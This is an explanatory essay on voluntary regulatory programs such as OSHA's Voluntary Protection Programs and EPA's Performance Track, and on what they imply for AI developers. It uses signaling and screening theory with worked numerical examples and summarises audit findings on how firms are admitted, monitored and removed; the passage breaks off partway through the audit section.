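# Voluntary regulatory programs as a way to tell careful firms from careless ones, and what they imply for AI developers

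## The problem of hidden safety effort and the idea of voluntary programs

In a voluntary regulatory program, a government agency, or sometimes a trade association, offers rewards to firms that choose to accept commitments beyond or alongside their existing legal duties. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, has run one since 1982. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had created more than sixty by the mid-2000s, according to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), though the agency's inspector general found counts ranging from 54 to 133, depending on the source. Customs services, aviation regulators and Mexico's environmental inspectorate run similar programs, and in recent years officials and legislators have brought the idea to AI developers.

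Under ordinary regulation, a government writes rules, sends inspectors and fines firms that break the rules, but much of what keeps a workplace or a product safe is hard to see from outside. Voluntary programs respond to this gap. *Safety effort* means what a firm spends and does to prevent harm, such as maintaining equipment, training workers, putting enough people on the night shift and leaving supervisors free to stop the line. An inspector can check a training certificate, but only people inside the firm know whether a supervisor would really stop the line when an order is late.

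### Why a regulator learns little from a clean record

Two solvent plants in the same district can have identical records, with no fires in ten years, even if one is less careful than the other. Suppose Plant A's technicians replace pressure-relief valves on schedule, and its shift leaders shut the process down when a gauge reads wrong, while Plant B's managers have put off replacing theirs three years in a row.

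A clean record would be slow to separate careful plants from careless ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that half of all plants are like A, with a 1 percent chance of a serious fire each year, and half are like B, with a 5 percent chance. After n years without a fire, the probability that a plant is one of the careful ones is 0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ). Ten clean years raise it from 50 percent to 60, and twenty years to about 70. To be 95 percent sure, the regulator would need 72 clean years, even though the careless plants are five times as likely to have a fire in any given year. A fire is far more informative, since only 19 percent of plants with at least one in ten years are careful, but fires are what the regulator wanted to prevent.

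Counting common mishaps gives a faster answer. If careful plants average one minor injury a year and careless plants three, a regulator who counts for five years and classes plants with ten or more injuries as careless will misjudge only about 3 percent of the careful plants and 7 percent of the careless ones. But minor injuries and catastrophes often have different causes, so a plant with few sprained backs may still have bad valves. Injury rates at small workplaces also depend heavily on chance. At a workplace with twenty full-time workers, a single injury raises the year's rate from zero to 5 per 100 workers. *Revisions to the Voluntary Protection Programs* (2000) addressed this problem in OSHA's own voluntary program by adding a second way to calculate rates, so that a small employer with an excellent safety system would not fail the entry test because of one bad year.

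Employers also keep the injury logs themselves. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, considers underreporting widespread and estimates that private industry has 5.0 to 7.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses a year, in a passage that appears in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. Unions have an interest in a high figure, but employers have a clear incentive to leave injuries off the log, and that incentive grows when a good record earns a reward.

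Regulators could make up for all this with frequent inspections, as they do in US mining, where the law requires inspectors to enter each underground mine at least four times a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026*. Most workplaces are inspected far less often. In 2002 OSHA and its state counterparts made almost 96,000 inspections among some 7 million worksites, or about one for every 73 sites, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Staffing has since become thinner. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* reports the AFL-CIO's 2026 count of 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces. At that level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace under its jurisdiction once. In West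 Virginia, six federal inspectors cover roughly 60,000 workplaces, according to Confined Space's *Next OSHA Inspection* (2026).

The 191-year average makes dangerous sites look more neglected than they are. OSHA picks targets by the injury rates of industries and worksites, and it inspects sites after deaths, serious injuries and complaints. A roofing contractor can therefore expect a visit much sooner than a bookshop. For rare disasters, though, this targeting relies on the same injury records that do little to distinguish Plant A from Plant B.

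Hiring more inspectors would help, up to a point. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of the regulated population would obey any rule because it was the law, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would go along as long as they thought the government would catch the evaders. These figures were his impression, not a measurement. Michael starts from them in *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations* (1996) and argues that detection and prosecution will always be incomplete and have decreasing returns, so past some level an agency does better to lower the cost of compliance or raise its benefits. He does not conclude that agencies can stop inspecting. If Bowles was even roughly right, most firms' good behavior depends on *background enforcement*, the inspections and penalties a firm faces if it stays outside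 any program.

### The offer

In a voluntary program, the regulator makes all firms an offer instead of trying to find out directly which ones are careful. The simplest model has two types: a *careful firm*, for which real safety costs little or is already in place, and a *careless firm*, for which it is expensive and absent. A week of questions from safety specialists is a nuisance to Plant A, which is careful, and a serious threat to Plant B, which is careless. If the reward is worth the nuisance but not the threat, A applies and B doesn't, and the regulator learns something that no accident record would have shown. Economists call this *screening*, in which the side that lacks the information sets terms and the other side reveals its type by accepting or declining. If every firm accepts, the regulator learns nothing about their types. An offer can also attract mainly the firms that the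 regulator least wants, which is called *adverse selection*. The programs in this field differ mostly in what they offer and how thoroughly they check.

Fewer inspections is the most obvious reward to offer, since regulators are short of inspectors. Sites in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) are exempt from scheduled inspections, although OSHA still inspects them after a death or a complaint. Flexible rules are worth most to firms whose equipment changes often. Under Project XL, EPA let a plant replace or modify specific requirements if the environmental results would be better, and Performance Track, a later EPA program, gave members flexible air permits and less frequent reporting. Faster clearance matters where delay costs money, as it does for an importer whose containers sit at a port. Relief from penalties rewards a firm for reporting its own problems. Nearly all of these rewards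 come with publicity. EPA gave Performance Track members certificates, a listing on its website and articles in the trade press, which may have been the main attraction for some firms.

Relief from penalties often takes the form of a *safe harbor*, a rule that shields a firm from stated legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. For example, EPA waives or reduces penalties for companies that audit themselves, disclose the violations they find and correct them. Inspection relief differs because a VPP site keeps all its duties under the workplace safety law, and the exemption changes only how often the site is inspected. Most proposals for AI developers are safe harbors. A company would hand over hazard evidence, meaning test results, incidents and near misses that show its system could cause serious harm, and would get some legal protection in exchange.

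The rewards would not separate careful firms from careless ones without *verification*, checks by the regulator or an outside auditor that members do what they claim. Programs check firms at entry and during membership, and can expel those that fail. VPP has the heaviest entry review of the American programs described here. Three to five OSHA staff spend about a week on site, reading records, walking the plant and interviewing workers. Members then send in yearly self-evaluations, and OSHA reviews them again every three to five years, according to the agency's current page on its *Voluntary Protection Programs*. The rules leave more discretion over expulsion. When injury rates at a site of the top ("Star") grade rise above the national average over three years, OSHA's regional administrator may allow it two years to bring them down. Project XL put the sanction in the contract, and EPA expected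 to make its enforcement relief conditional on the plant's meeting the requirements it had signed.

Checking firms takes up the staff time that inspection relief is supposed to free. In 2003 OSHA wanted to expand VPP from about 1,000 sites to 8,000. At three to five people for a week each, the entry reviews alone would have taken 21,000 to 35,000 person-weeks, or roughly 400 to 700 years of one person's work. OSHA officials acknowledged to GAO that expanding would be difficult with their existing resources. Checks that need less staff time are easy to scale but also easy to fool. Michael compared programs in workplace safety, pollution, food and transport, and found that the more successful ones gave firms discretion they were competent to use, offset their extra costs, and combined self-reporting with close monitoring and a remaining threat of ordinary enforcement. The list is useful, but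 it comes from one scholar's reading of case histories, not a statistical test.

### The programs

The table lists eight programs that have operated outside AI, one European code for AI developers and one Californian bill. The dates for the OSHA and EPA membership programs come from the agencies' own notices. OSHA adopted VPP on July 2, 1982, and the program is still running. *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026), in Occupational Health & Safety, reports that in June 2026 the association of member sites endorsed OSHA's decision to align VPP with the agency's general safety guidance. EPA invited the first proposals for Project XL on May 23, 1995, in *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1995), with a goal of fifty projects. An archived EPA page shows that the agency had stopped taking new ones by January 2003. Sources give two end dates for Performance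 Track. EPA's administrator halted it by memorandum on March 16, 2009, and its formal termination, announced in the Federal Register (2009), took effect on May 14.

| Program | Who runs it | Start and end | Reward | Entry test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | OSHA | Since July 1982 | No scheduled inspections | Low injury rates, working safety system, onsite review |
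| Project XL | EPA | May 1995; no new proposals from January 2003 | Changes to specific rules | Proposal that promises better results than the rules would give |
| Performance Track | EPA | June 2000 to May 2009 | Low priority for routine inspections, lighter paperwork, publicity | Compliance record, management system, goals beyond the law |
| Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism | US customs agency | Since November 2001 | Fewer cargo examinations, faster clearance | Security profile and vetting |
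| Responsible Care | US chemical industry's trade association | Since 1988 | Reputation | Pledge to follow the program's principles |
| Audit Policy | EPA | Since December 1995 | Reduced or waived penalties | Firm finds, promptly reports and corrects its own violation |
| Clean Industry | Mexico's environmental enforcement agency | Since 1992 | Certificate, relief from inspections | Private audit and completion of agreed repairs |
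| Aviation Safety Action Program | US Federal Aviation Administration, with airlines | Since 1997 | Little or no punishment for reported errors | Prompt report; no crime or deliberate disregard of safety |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Since July 2025 | Simpler proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act | Signature |
| SB 813 | California (a bill) | Introduced in 2025 | Legal credit in lawsuits | Certification by a private body |

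EPA's entry tests were less physical than OSHA's. *Performance Track May Have Fallen Off Track* (2009), an article in the trade magazine *Environmental Protection*, reports that applicants to Performance Track had to show a strong compliance record and internal systems for managing their environmental impact, set three-year goals beyond their legal requirements, engage in community outreach and report their results. Outreach is a weak test for clean plants, since a dirty plant with a good communications office can do it too. In 1997 EPA singled out three of Project XL's eight selection criteria as defining the program: superior environmental performance, regulatory flexibility and the involvement of stakeholders such as neighbors and local governments.

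### Were members safer, or did they become safer?

OSHA removes VPP sites from its inspection lists, and it reports that the average member loses workdays to injury at a rate at least 50 percent below its industry's average. In a fact sheet, it attributes this to the safety systems that members develop. That may be right, but a site must already have an injury rate below its industry's average to join, so members compared well with their industry before membership could have changed anything.

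The two explanations have names. A *selection effect* is the part of the difference that was there anyway, because safer firms are the ones that join. A *treatment effect* is the part that membership caused. Let a be the injury rate of firms outside a program, c the rate of members, and b the rate that those same members would have had if they had stayed out. Then

a − c = (a − b) + (b − c),

where a − b is selection and b − c is treatment. Say that outsiders average 4 injuries per 100 workers and members 2. If members would have had 2 in any case, the whole gap is selection; if they would have had 3, it splits evenly. Researchers can measure a and c, subject to honest logs. They can never observe b, and have to estimate it from similar firms that did not join or from the members' own past.

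Comparing members' injury rates before and after they joined can mislead in two ways. In 2003, a site that met the other conditions could enter VPP with a below-average injury rate in just one of its three most recent years. Some entrants had probably had a lucky year, and their rates would drift back up afterwards whatever the program did for them. Applicants also needed to have had a safety program in place for at least a year. If a firm set one up in order to qualify, part of the benefit came before membership, and the comparison will miss it.

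Membership in a voluntary program does sometimes lead a firm to do more for safety. GAO's investigators visited a small maker of hydrogen equipment that belonged to a sister program of VPP for small businesses. A state consultant had suggested a sprinkler system in a new building. The fire department did not require one and the managers saw no danger to workers, but they paid for an expensive system because they valued their standing in the program. It is unclear how often this happens. GAO heard similar accounts at nine worksites but concluded that much of the evidence for the programs was anecdotal.

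Which effect matters depends on what the regulator wants. OSHA has argued in a fact sheet that VPP lets it concentrate inspections on higher-risk workplaces. Selection is enough for that purpose, because if the members are the careful firms, inspectors lose little by skipping them, even if no member improves. A regulator who hopes to reduce accidents among the members themselves needs a treatment effect. The worst outcome is a program that attracts firms good at public relations, which the regulator then stops inspecting. Coglianese and Nash's conclusion about Performance Track is uncomfortably close to this, since they found that its members were most distinguished by a taste for outreach to government and community groups. So for each program, we need to find out whether the careful firms joined and whether joining made members safer.

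## When a voluntary program separates careful firms from careless ones

Employers and insurers have the same problem as the safety regulator. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and an insurer cannot see how carefully a customer drives. Both can learn something from what people choose if the choice is harder or more expensive for some people than for others. Economists worked out the theory for these two cases in the 1970s.

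### Signaling and screening

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Workers can buy education, which does nothing for their productivity. Each unit costs the weaker workers 1, in money and effort, and the stronger workers one half. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays accordingly. A weaker worker nets 1 with no education and 2 − y* with y* units, so he gets none if y* is above 1. A stronger worker nets 2 − y*/2 with y* units, which is more than 1 as long as y* is below 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, the stronger workers get y* units, the weaker ones get none, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct.

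This is *signaling*, in which the side with the information takes a burdensome step to show its type. When the types choose differently, economists call the result a *separating outcome*. It depends on the step being less burdensome for the workers the employer wants.

A requirement can also survive without revealing anything. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the employer pays 1 to workers below the bar and the average value, 1.5, to everyone else. Every worker will then clear any bar below 0.5, the employer will find that educated workers are worth 1.5 on average, and nobody will have a reason to change. In this *pooling outcome*, workers pay for a credential that carries no information. Spence notes that a signal can also fail if workers can buy only one unit or three, when one unit would not set the stronger workers apart and three would cost them too much. It can fail, too,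 if education makes everybody so much more productive that everybody buys it. Voluntary programs can have the same problem. An energy-saving plan that pays for itself at every plant may be well worth promoting, but the regulator learns nothing about a plant from its agreement to the plan.

In Spence's market the workers move first. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied screening, where the insurers move first. Customers know their own chance of an accident, but the insurers don't. If insurers sold full coverage at a price that suited low-risk customers, high-risk customers would buy it too, and the insurers would lose money. So the cheap policy has to limit coverage tightly enough that high-risk customers prefer to pay more for full coverage.

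The limit on low-risk customers' coverage can be severe. Suppose insurance customers each have wealth of 100 and may lose 75 of it. Half have a 50 percent chance of the loss and half have a 20 percent chance, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common way to represent dislike of risk. High-risk customers then buy full coverage at their own fair price. Low-risk customers can buy coverage at their lower fair price, but for only about 13 of the 75. High-risk customers gain nothing from this limit, since they would get the same policy if everyone were high-risk. Careful firms are like the low-risk customers, because they have to pay for site reviews and paperwork that would be pointless if careless firms did not exist.

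Competition puts insurers in a worse position than a regulator. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that a single policy for everyone cannot last, because a rival can always design one that attracts only the low-risk customers. They also found that when high-risk customers are few, there may be no stable set of policies. A safety agency usually has no rival to undercut its offer, but the reward it offers creates a different problem.

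### Inspection relief is worth more to the careless firm

In Spence's example, reaching the required level of education raises everyone's pay by the same amount. Relief from inspection, by contrast, is worth most to the least careful firms. An inspection takes staff time and causes some disruption at a careful firm, but it may lead to fines, forced repairs and a shutdown at a careless one.

Some invented figures, in thousands of dollars a year, show how large the difference can be. Outside the program, a firm has a 30 percent chance of an inspection each year, and inside it a 5 percent chance. An inspection costs a careful firm 40 and a careless one 220. Relief takes 25 percentage points off the chance of an inspection, so it is worth 0.25 × 40 = 10 to the careful firm and 0.25 × 220 = 55 to the careless one. To separate the two, the program has to satisfy two conditions:

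cost of joining for the careful firm < 10

cost of joining for the careless firm > 55

In Spence's model, the signal costs one type of worker twice as much as the other. A twofold difference would not be enough here, because an entry test that costs the careful firm just under 10 would cost the careless firm just under 20, and the careless firm would still pay it. The test has to cost the careless firm more than five and a half times as much as it costs the careful one.

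Suppose joining costs the careful firm 8, mostly for paperwork and hosting reviewers. It pays 0.30 × 40 = 12 a year outside the program and 8 + 0.05 × 40 = 10 inside, so it joins, saving only 2. The careless firm pays 0.30 × 220 = 66 outside. It could become careful for 70 a year and then join, but that would cost 70 + 8 + 2 = 80, more than staying out. It could also fake being careful by spending 15 a year to write manuals, coach workers for their interviews and tidy up before the visit. If nobody notices, it pays 15 + 0.05 × 220 = 26 in total.

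If the entry test checks only paperwork, both firms join. The careful firm saves 2 and the careless firm saves 40. The regulator inspected 30 of every 100 careless firms each year before the program, and now it inspects 5.

A more demanding paper test doesn't help. The relief is worth only 10 to the careful firm, so it would stay out if entry cost more than that. Without real checking, the careless firm would still fake its way in and save 40, so every member would be careless, which is adverse selection. If the regulator also checked well enough to deter faking, nobody would join.

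### How much checking is enough

Now suppose the regulator looks for fakers, fines them 100 and returns them to ordinary inspection. A firm caught faking pays 15 + 100 + 66 = 181 instead of 26, a difference of 155. If the chance of detection is d, faking costs 26 + 155d on average, and staying out costs 66. Faking therefore costs more than staying out when d exceeds 40/155, or about 26 percent. Above that rate, the careful firm still joins and the careless firm stays out, so the regulator can tell them apart by their choice. A firm deciding whether to report its own violations faces much the same comparison, between a smaller cost now and the chance of a larger one later.

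A more generous reward requires more checking. If members faced no inspections, relief would be worth 12 to the careful firm and 66 to the careless one, and the regulator would have to catch about 31 percent of fakers instead of 26. The extra relief would do little for recruitment, since the careful firm was already willing to join.

At 26 percent detection, the program has a selection effect but no treatment effect. To get the careless firm to improve, the regulator has to raise the cost of staying outside the program by inspecting outsiders more often. The table gives each firm's yearly cost at three inspection rates for outsiders, with detection still at 26 percent and the penalty unchanged.

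| Choice | Outside inspection 30% | Outside inspection 40% | Outside inspection 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful firm stays out | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Careful firm joins | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Careless firm stays out, unchanged | 66 | 88 | 132 |
| Careless firm fakes, with 26% detection | 66.3 | 72 | 83.5 |
| Careless firm improves and joins | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Careless firm improves and stays out | 82 | 86 | 94 |

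At a 60 percent outside inspection rate, the careless firm does best to improve and join. In the middle column, where outside inspection rises from 30 to 40 percent and detection stays the same, it joins and fakes the improvements, because membership now shields it from more inspections. With these figures, faking is the cheapest choice for any outside rate between roughly 30 and 54 percent. A regulator that increases ordinary inspections therefore also has to increase its checks on members, to about 31 percent detection in the middle column, or the program will fill with careless firms.

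The last row also limits how much credit the program deserves. At a 60 percent inspection rate, the careless firm would improve even without a program, since improving and staying out costs 94 and carrying on as before costs 132. The program saves the firm a further 14 and gives inspectors much less work. In this example, the offer itself makes a careless firm improve only when the inspection rate outside the program is between about 36 and 39 percent, and only if the regulator catches enough fakers. Other figures would give a wider or narrower band, but in general the threat of inspection changes the careless firm's behavior more than the program does.

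The program can help support that threat by freeing up inspections. Suppose a regulator can make 30 inspections a year across 100 firms, half of them careful. Once the 50 careful firms join, they need only 2 or 3 inspections in total, and the remaining 27 or 28 raise the inspection rate for the 50 outsiders from 30 percent to about 55 percent. That is just enough to make improving cheaper than faking. This calculation leaves out the staff time needed to review applicants and catch fakers, which OSHA's experience with its program suggests is large. Still, the freed inspections give even a regulator that cares only about accidents a reason to want a selection effect. Mexico's environmental authorities seem to have used their Clean Industry certificates to redirect inspections in this way.

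### When the regulator makes mistakes

So far the regulator has sometimes missed a faker but has never accused a careful firm. The careful firm's margin is only 2. If reviewers wrongly judge it a faker, it pays the fine of 100 and loses relief worth 10, so it will stay out if the chance of this exceeds 2/110, or 1.8 percent. Raising the fine to 300 means the regulator needs to catch only 11 percent of fakers, but it also lowers the false accusation rate the careful firm will tolerate to 0.6 percent. The test then has to be more than 17 times as likely to flag a faker as a careful firm, compared with about 14 times when the fine is 100.

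Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, found the same tension in regulated activities that people are free to avoid. In their example, the regulator checks everyone but judges correctly three times in four, and the cost of obeying the rule is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Some participants gain 1.5 from taking part and others gain 0.5. With a penalty of 1, half of the high-gain group and a quarter of the low-gain group comply, and the rest of the low-gain group stays away. If the regulator doubles the penalty, the whole high-gain group complies and the whole low-gain group leaves, because even those who obey the rule expect to lose 0.5, their entire gain, to mistaken penalties. Where the low-gain group makes up more than two-thirds of the population, the heavier penalty reduces the number of people who comply.

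Rewards can also attract violators. When Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov replace the penalty of 1 with a reward of 1 for those judged compliant, the whole low-gain group takes part, but half of them break the rule and hope to be judged compliant by mistake. Two-thirds of the participants added by this change are violators. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), an article on rewards for compliance when participation is optional, also concludes that the largest possible penalty may not be the best one.

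Drug approval works the same way. A company that knows its drug is useless will still pay for a trial if the chance of a false positive, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. With a 5 percent chance and a profit of $1 billion, any trial that costs less than $50 million is profitable on average. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) ask how a regulator should set its statistical threshold when applicants have private beliefs about their product and consider the threshold when deciding whether to apply. A stricter threshold rejects more bad applications and also discourages some companies from applying.

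Baker and Malani (2022) argue in *Compromising Accuracy to Encourage Regulatory Participation* that mistaken approvals can be useful. If a voluntary test never made mistakes, no noncompliant firm would take it, and the regulator would never examine one. A test that sometimes passes noncompliant firms gives them a reason to take it, and the regulator catches some of those that do. Consumers and investors know about the errors and so trust the certificate less, but Baker and Malani find that society can still be better off if identifying noncompliant firms matters most.

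Baker and Malani's earlier paper on product liability, *Does Accuracy Improve the Information Value of Trials?*, makes a related point about courts. In its model, consumers cannot tell a firm that has never been sued from one that settled quietly. More accurate courts inform consumers better, but only if producers go to trial, so perfect accuracy doesn't give consumers the most information.

How well the argument applies to inspection relief depends on what happens to the firms that fail. With the fine of 100, careless firms apply only if the regulator catches fewer than about 26 percent of them. If it catches 25 percent, then out of 100 careless firms its checks on members catch 25, and routine inspections reach about 4 of the other 75, for a total of 29. Ordinary inspections would have reached 30 with no program. The regulator gains nothing from mistaken approvals in this case, because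 the careless firms it approves are inspected less often. Without the fine, careless firms keep applying until detection reaches 73 percent. At 50 percent, the regulator would find more than 50 of the 100, compared with 30 under no program. But it has to be lenient with the firms it finds. If it singles them out for heavy inspection afterwards, other careless firms will expect the same and stay away.

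Baker and Malani's point also matters less when the program already separates careful firms from careless ones. If every careful firm joins, any firm that stays out is careless, and the regulator doesn't need to attract it. Their case is strongest when many careful firms also stay out, perhaps because they are small and joining costs them more than 10.

### Doing more than the law requires

A firm may also move first, as Spence's workers do, and go beyond the law without any program. The two standard economic explanations are that customers may pay more for a cleaner product and that firms may hope to head off stricter rules. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) offers a third, in which the firm wants the stricter rules.

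His model has two firms and a government that doesn't know how much a cleaner technology costs. Firm 1 can use the technology more cheaply than firm 2. In the first period there is no rule, and firm 1 decides whether to adopt the technology at a loss. The government then updates its estimate of the cost and decides whether to require the technology in the second period. If it does, both firms' costs rise, but firm 2's rise by more, and firm 1 gains enough customers to come out ahead. Adopting early is a credible signal because firm 1 loses more by doing so when the technology is expensive. Announcing that the technology is cheap would not convince anyone, since firm 1 gains from the rule whether or not that is true.

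For this to happen, the stricter rule has to be good for society only if the technology turns out to be cheap, and the government has to be doubtful enough that it would not impose the rule without the signal. Firm 1 also has to care enough about later profits. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, early adoption is an honest signal as long as the period after the rule counts for no more than 1.65 times the period before it. Beyond that, firm 1 gains so much from the rule that it has an incentive to adopt early even when the technology is expensive. In the more plausible of the two possible outcomes, it sometimes does so, and the government sometimes imposes a rule that makes society worse off. A signal, like an entry test, can therefore fail because it costs too little relative to what the firm gains.

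Denicolò gives two cases that fit this account. In 1992 California's air regulator introduced gasoline standards that the oil industry's association strongly opposed. Arco, the largest firm, supported them. It had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base the standard on it. A study that Denicolò cites found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the mid-1980s DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits while it held patents on the substitutes. These cases are suggestive, but they can't establish the firms' motives, and Denicolò himself considers the conditions restrictive.

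He models firms that act alone, not members of a voluntary program, but his argument has two implications for programs. The encouraging one is that tougher rules for everyone are worth more to firms with low compliance costs, so this reward helps a program attract the firms it wants, whereas inspection relief does the opposite. The discouraging one is that a member that beats its targets shows the regulator that they could be tighter, so unless it has an advantage over its rivals, it has good reason not to show how much it can do. The signal is also too narrow for a regulator interested in safety as a whole, because Arco's gasoline showed that Arco could make one clean product cheaply, not that it ran its refineries with care.

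### Paying the reward after the inspection

If a program rewards firms with fewer inspections, a firm that fakes being careful benefits whenever no inspector comes. Recent theory suggests saving the reward for firms that pass an inspection. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, study a government that buys from a supplier whose costs it doesn't know. The government can offer a menu of quantities and payments, and it can pay for an inspection that reveals the true cost. Under the best arrangement, a supplier that isn't inspected gets back only the cost it reported, and only suppliers whose reports an inspection has confirmed get a bonus. A supplier that lies can gain only when it isn't inspected, which is when the payment is low. The government never needs to inspect any type of supplier with certainty.

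In the worked example, suppose members keep the same 30 percent chance of an inspection as outsiders, and a member that passes one receives 30. The careful firm joins because it expects to pay 8 + 0.30 × (40 − 30) = 11, compared with 12 outside. The faker stays out because it would pay 15 + 66 = 81 as a member, before any fine, compared with 66 outside. The regulator needs no separate effort to catch fakers, provided that an inspection always exposes them. But it gives up the staff savings that made relief attractive, and it has to find a bonus. An agency with no money for one might use a public award, but an award may be worth a lot to a firm that cares mainly about its reputation.

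In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh 2026), the regulator can't use payments, only standards and inspections. Only the firm knows the strictest pollution limit it could accept without shutting down. In the best arrangement, the regulator gives the cleanest firms a common, strict limit and doesn't inspect them. It inspects some of the firms that claim to need a looser limit, and gives those found to be truthful an even looser one. Firms with the highest costs get no workable limit and drop out.

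The cleanest firms can go without inspections because firms are tempted to pose as dirtier than they are to get a looser limit, and none would pose as cleaner to get a stricter one. This is promising for a voluntary program, since a demanding standard can sort firms by itself and leave inspectors free to check those that ask for exceptions. But Ahmadzadeh assumes that a firm obeys the limit it accepts. That is reasonable for a smokestack with a meter on it, but much less so for a promise that shift leaders will stop the line, where the regulator must again look for firms that only pretend to be careful.

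The arrangement also depends on the regulator keeping its promises. Once an inspection has shown that a firm could meet a tighter limit, the regulator would rather impose that limit than grant the promised leniency, and firms that foresee this have less reason to tell the truth. Ahmadzadeh finds that a regulator that can bind itself to standards, but not to inspections, can still do fairly well. It announces that any firm due for an inspection will face an impossibly strict limit if it isn't inspected, so the regulator gains nothing by skipping the inspection. A regulator that can bind itself only to inspections does no better and may do worse, because it may have to inspect some high-cost firms that it would otherwise exclude.

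Regulators can drop voluntary programs fairly easily, as the sudden end of Performance Track showed. In the worked example, the careful firm pays 8 to enter and the relief is worth 10, so it will join only if it thinks the chance of losing the promised relief is below 20 percent. A faker that expects no checks will join even if that chance is as high as 70 percent. A regulator with a reputation for dropping its programs will therefore lose the careful firms first.

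## Fewer inspections as the reward: OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

A program that rewards firms with fewer inspections has to catch enough of the firms that only pretend to be careful, about a quarter in the worked example. OSHA's VPP offers this reward, and auditors have twice reviewed its files to see which sites OSHA kept in the program and on what evidence.

### How a site gets in

An employer usually applies for a single worksite. The current rules are in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect on June 16, 2026. A site can't apply while OSHA has an open investigation there, while the employer is contesting a citation, or if the site has had a confirmed willful violation in the past five years. At a unionized site, every union has to sign the application or state that it doesn't object, and the site no longer qualifies if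 a union later withdraws its support. Unions can therefore veto participation, and their members know whether a supervisor would really stop the line for a hazard. Non-union applicants also need their employees' support, but managers can stage that more easily.

The injury test uses two rates. One counts all recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, and the other counts only those that lead to time off, restricted work or a transfer. For the top grade, both of a site's three-year rates must be below the industry average for at least one of the three most recent years, so in effect the site has to beat its industry's worst recent year. Small employers, mainly those with sites of fewer than 250 workers, can use an alternative calculation.

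The site also needs a safety management system that has worked for at least a year. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems*, OSHA now requires the system to have seven elements, up from four in the January 2020 rules. The seven are management leadership, worker participation, finding hazards, controlling them, training, evaluating the program, and coordination with contractors and staffing agencies. The criteria include holding managers to the same disciplinary rules as workers and tracking each reported hazard until someone has fixed it.

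OSHA then sends a team to the site, normally within six months of accepting the application. The team members don't act as inspectors, and some may be OSHA-trained volunteers from other VPP companies. OSHA arranges the date with the company, so managers have time to tidy up. The team recalculates the injury rates from the site's logs and compares them with accident and first-aid reports. It also chooses which workers to interview, speaks to them in private and leaves their names out of its notes. The interviews would probably be the hardest part for a careless firm to fake, since it would have to coach everyone the team might pick, including contractors' employees.

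If the team finds hazards, the site has up to 90 days to fix them and must protect workers in the meantime. OSHA turns to enforcement only if managers refuse. Once the site has fixed everything, the team leader deletes any mention of these hazards and the team's recommendations from the report before it goes into a public file, so outsiders can't learn from it what the reviewers found wrong.

Sites that meet every requirement enter at the Star grade, which has no time limit. Merit is for sites that have a good safety system with some gaps, or injury rates that are too high. Merit normally lasts up to three years, and the site has to bring its rates down within two. A third grade, Demonstration, tests safety systems that don't fit the usual model. If a site qualifies for none of the three grades, OSHA returns its application, and the site can try again once it has met the requirements for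 a year. So a careless site risks little by applying, apart from the cost of preparing, as long as it fixes the hazards the team points out.

OSHA can take applicants off its list for scheduled inspections up to 75 days before their review, and members stay off it. OSHA still investigates complaints, deaths, catastrophes and serious injuries at their sites. At the 2002 rate of about one inspection for every 73 worksites, even complete exemption would be worth only about $550 a year to the careful firm in the worked example and $3,000 to the careless one. Exemption is worth more in industries that OSHA targets, but many members probably care more about the plaque, the flag and the right to print the VPP logo on their letterhead.

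### Staying in and being removed

Members include their injury figures in the self-evaluation they send OSHA every February. OSHA can make a Star site's next review shorter if the site's record has been clean since the last one. The shorter review still covers every element of the safety system but concentrates on what has changed. A site can't have one if it has had a death or a citation for a willful, repeated or especially serious violation since its last review.

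A Star site whose rates no longer pass the injury test has two years to bring them down under a plan agreed with OSHA. OSHA encourages the site to withdraw if rates are still rising after the first year, and can expel it if they are too high after the second. It approves consecutive plans only in extreme circumstances. If a review finds that part of the safety system has deteriorated, the site has 90 days to restore it and then spends a year on conditional status. OSHA can also expel members for falsifying records or failing to report an amputation, and may expel them after a death at the site.

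The program's rules give OSHA many chances to catch a careless member. But the agency's regional offices usually ask a site to withdraw before they move to expel it, and they decide how much to investigate after an accident.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) used a random sample of 184 member files to represent Star sites under federal OSHA, with a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. The auditors also looked at all 30 member sites where they knew of a death between January 2003 and August 2008, which had 32 deaths in total. OSHA's rules required its regional offices to review each site's safety system after a death and consider whether the site should stay in the program, but none of the 30 files recorded what the program's staff had done.

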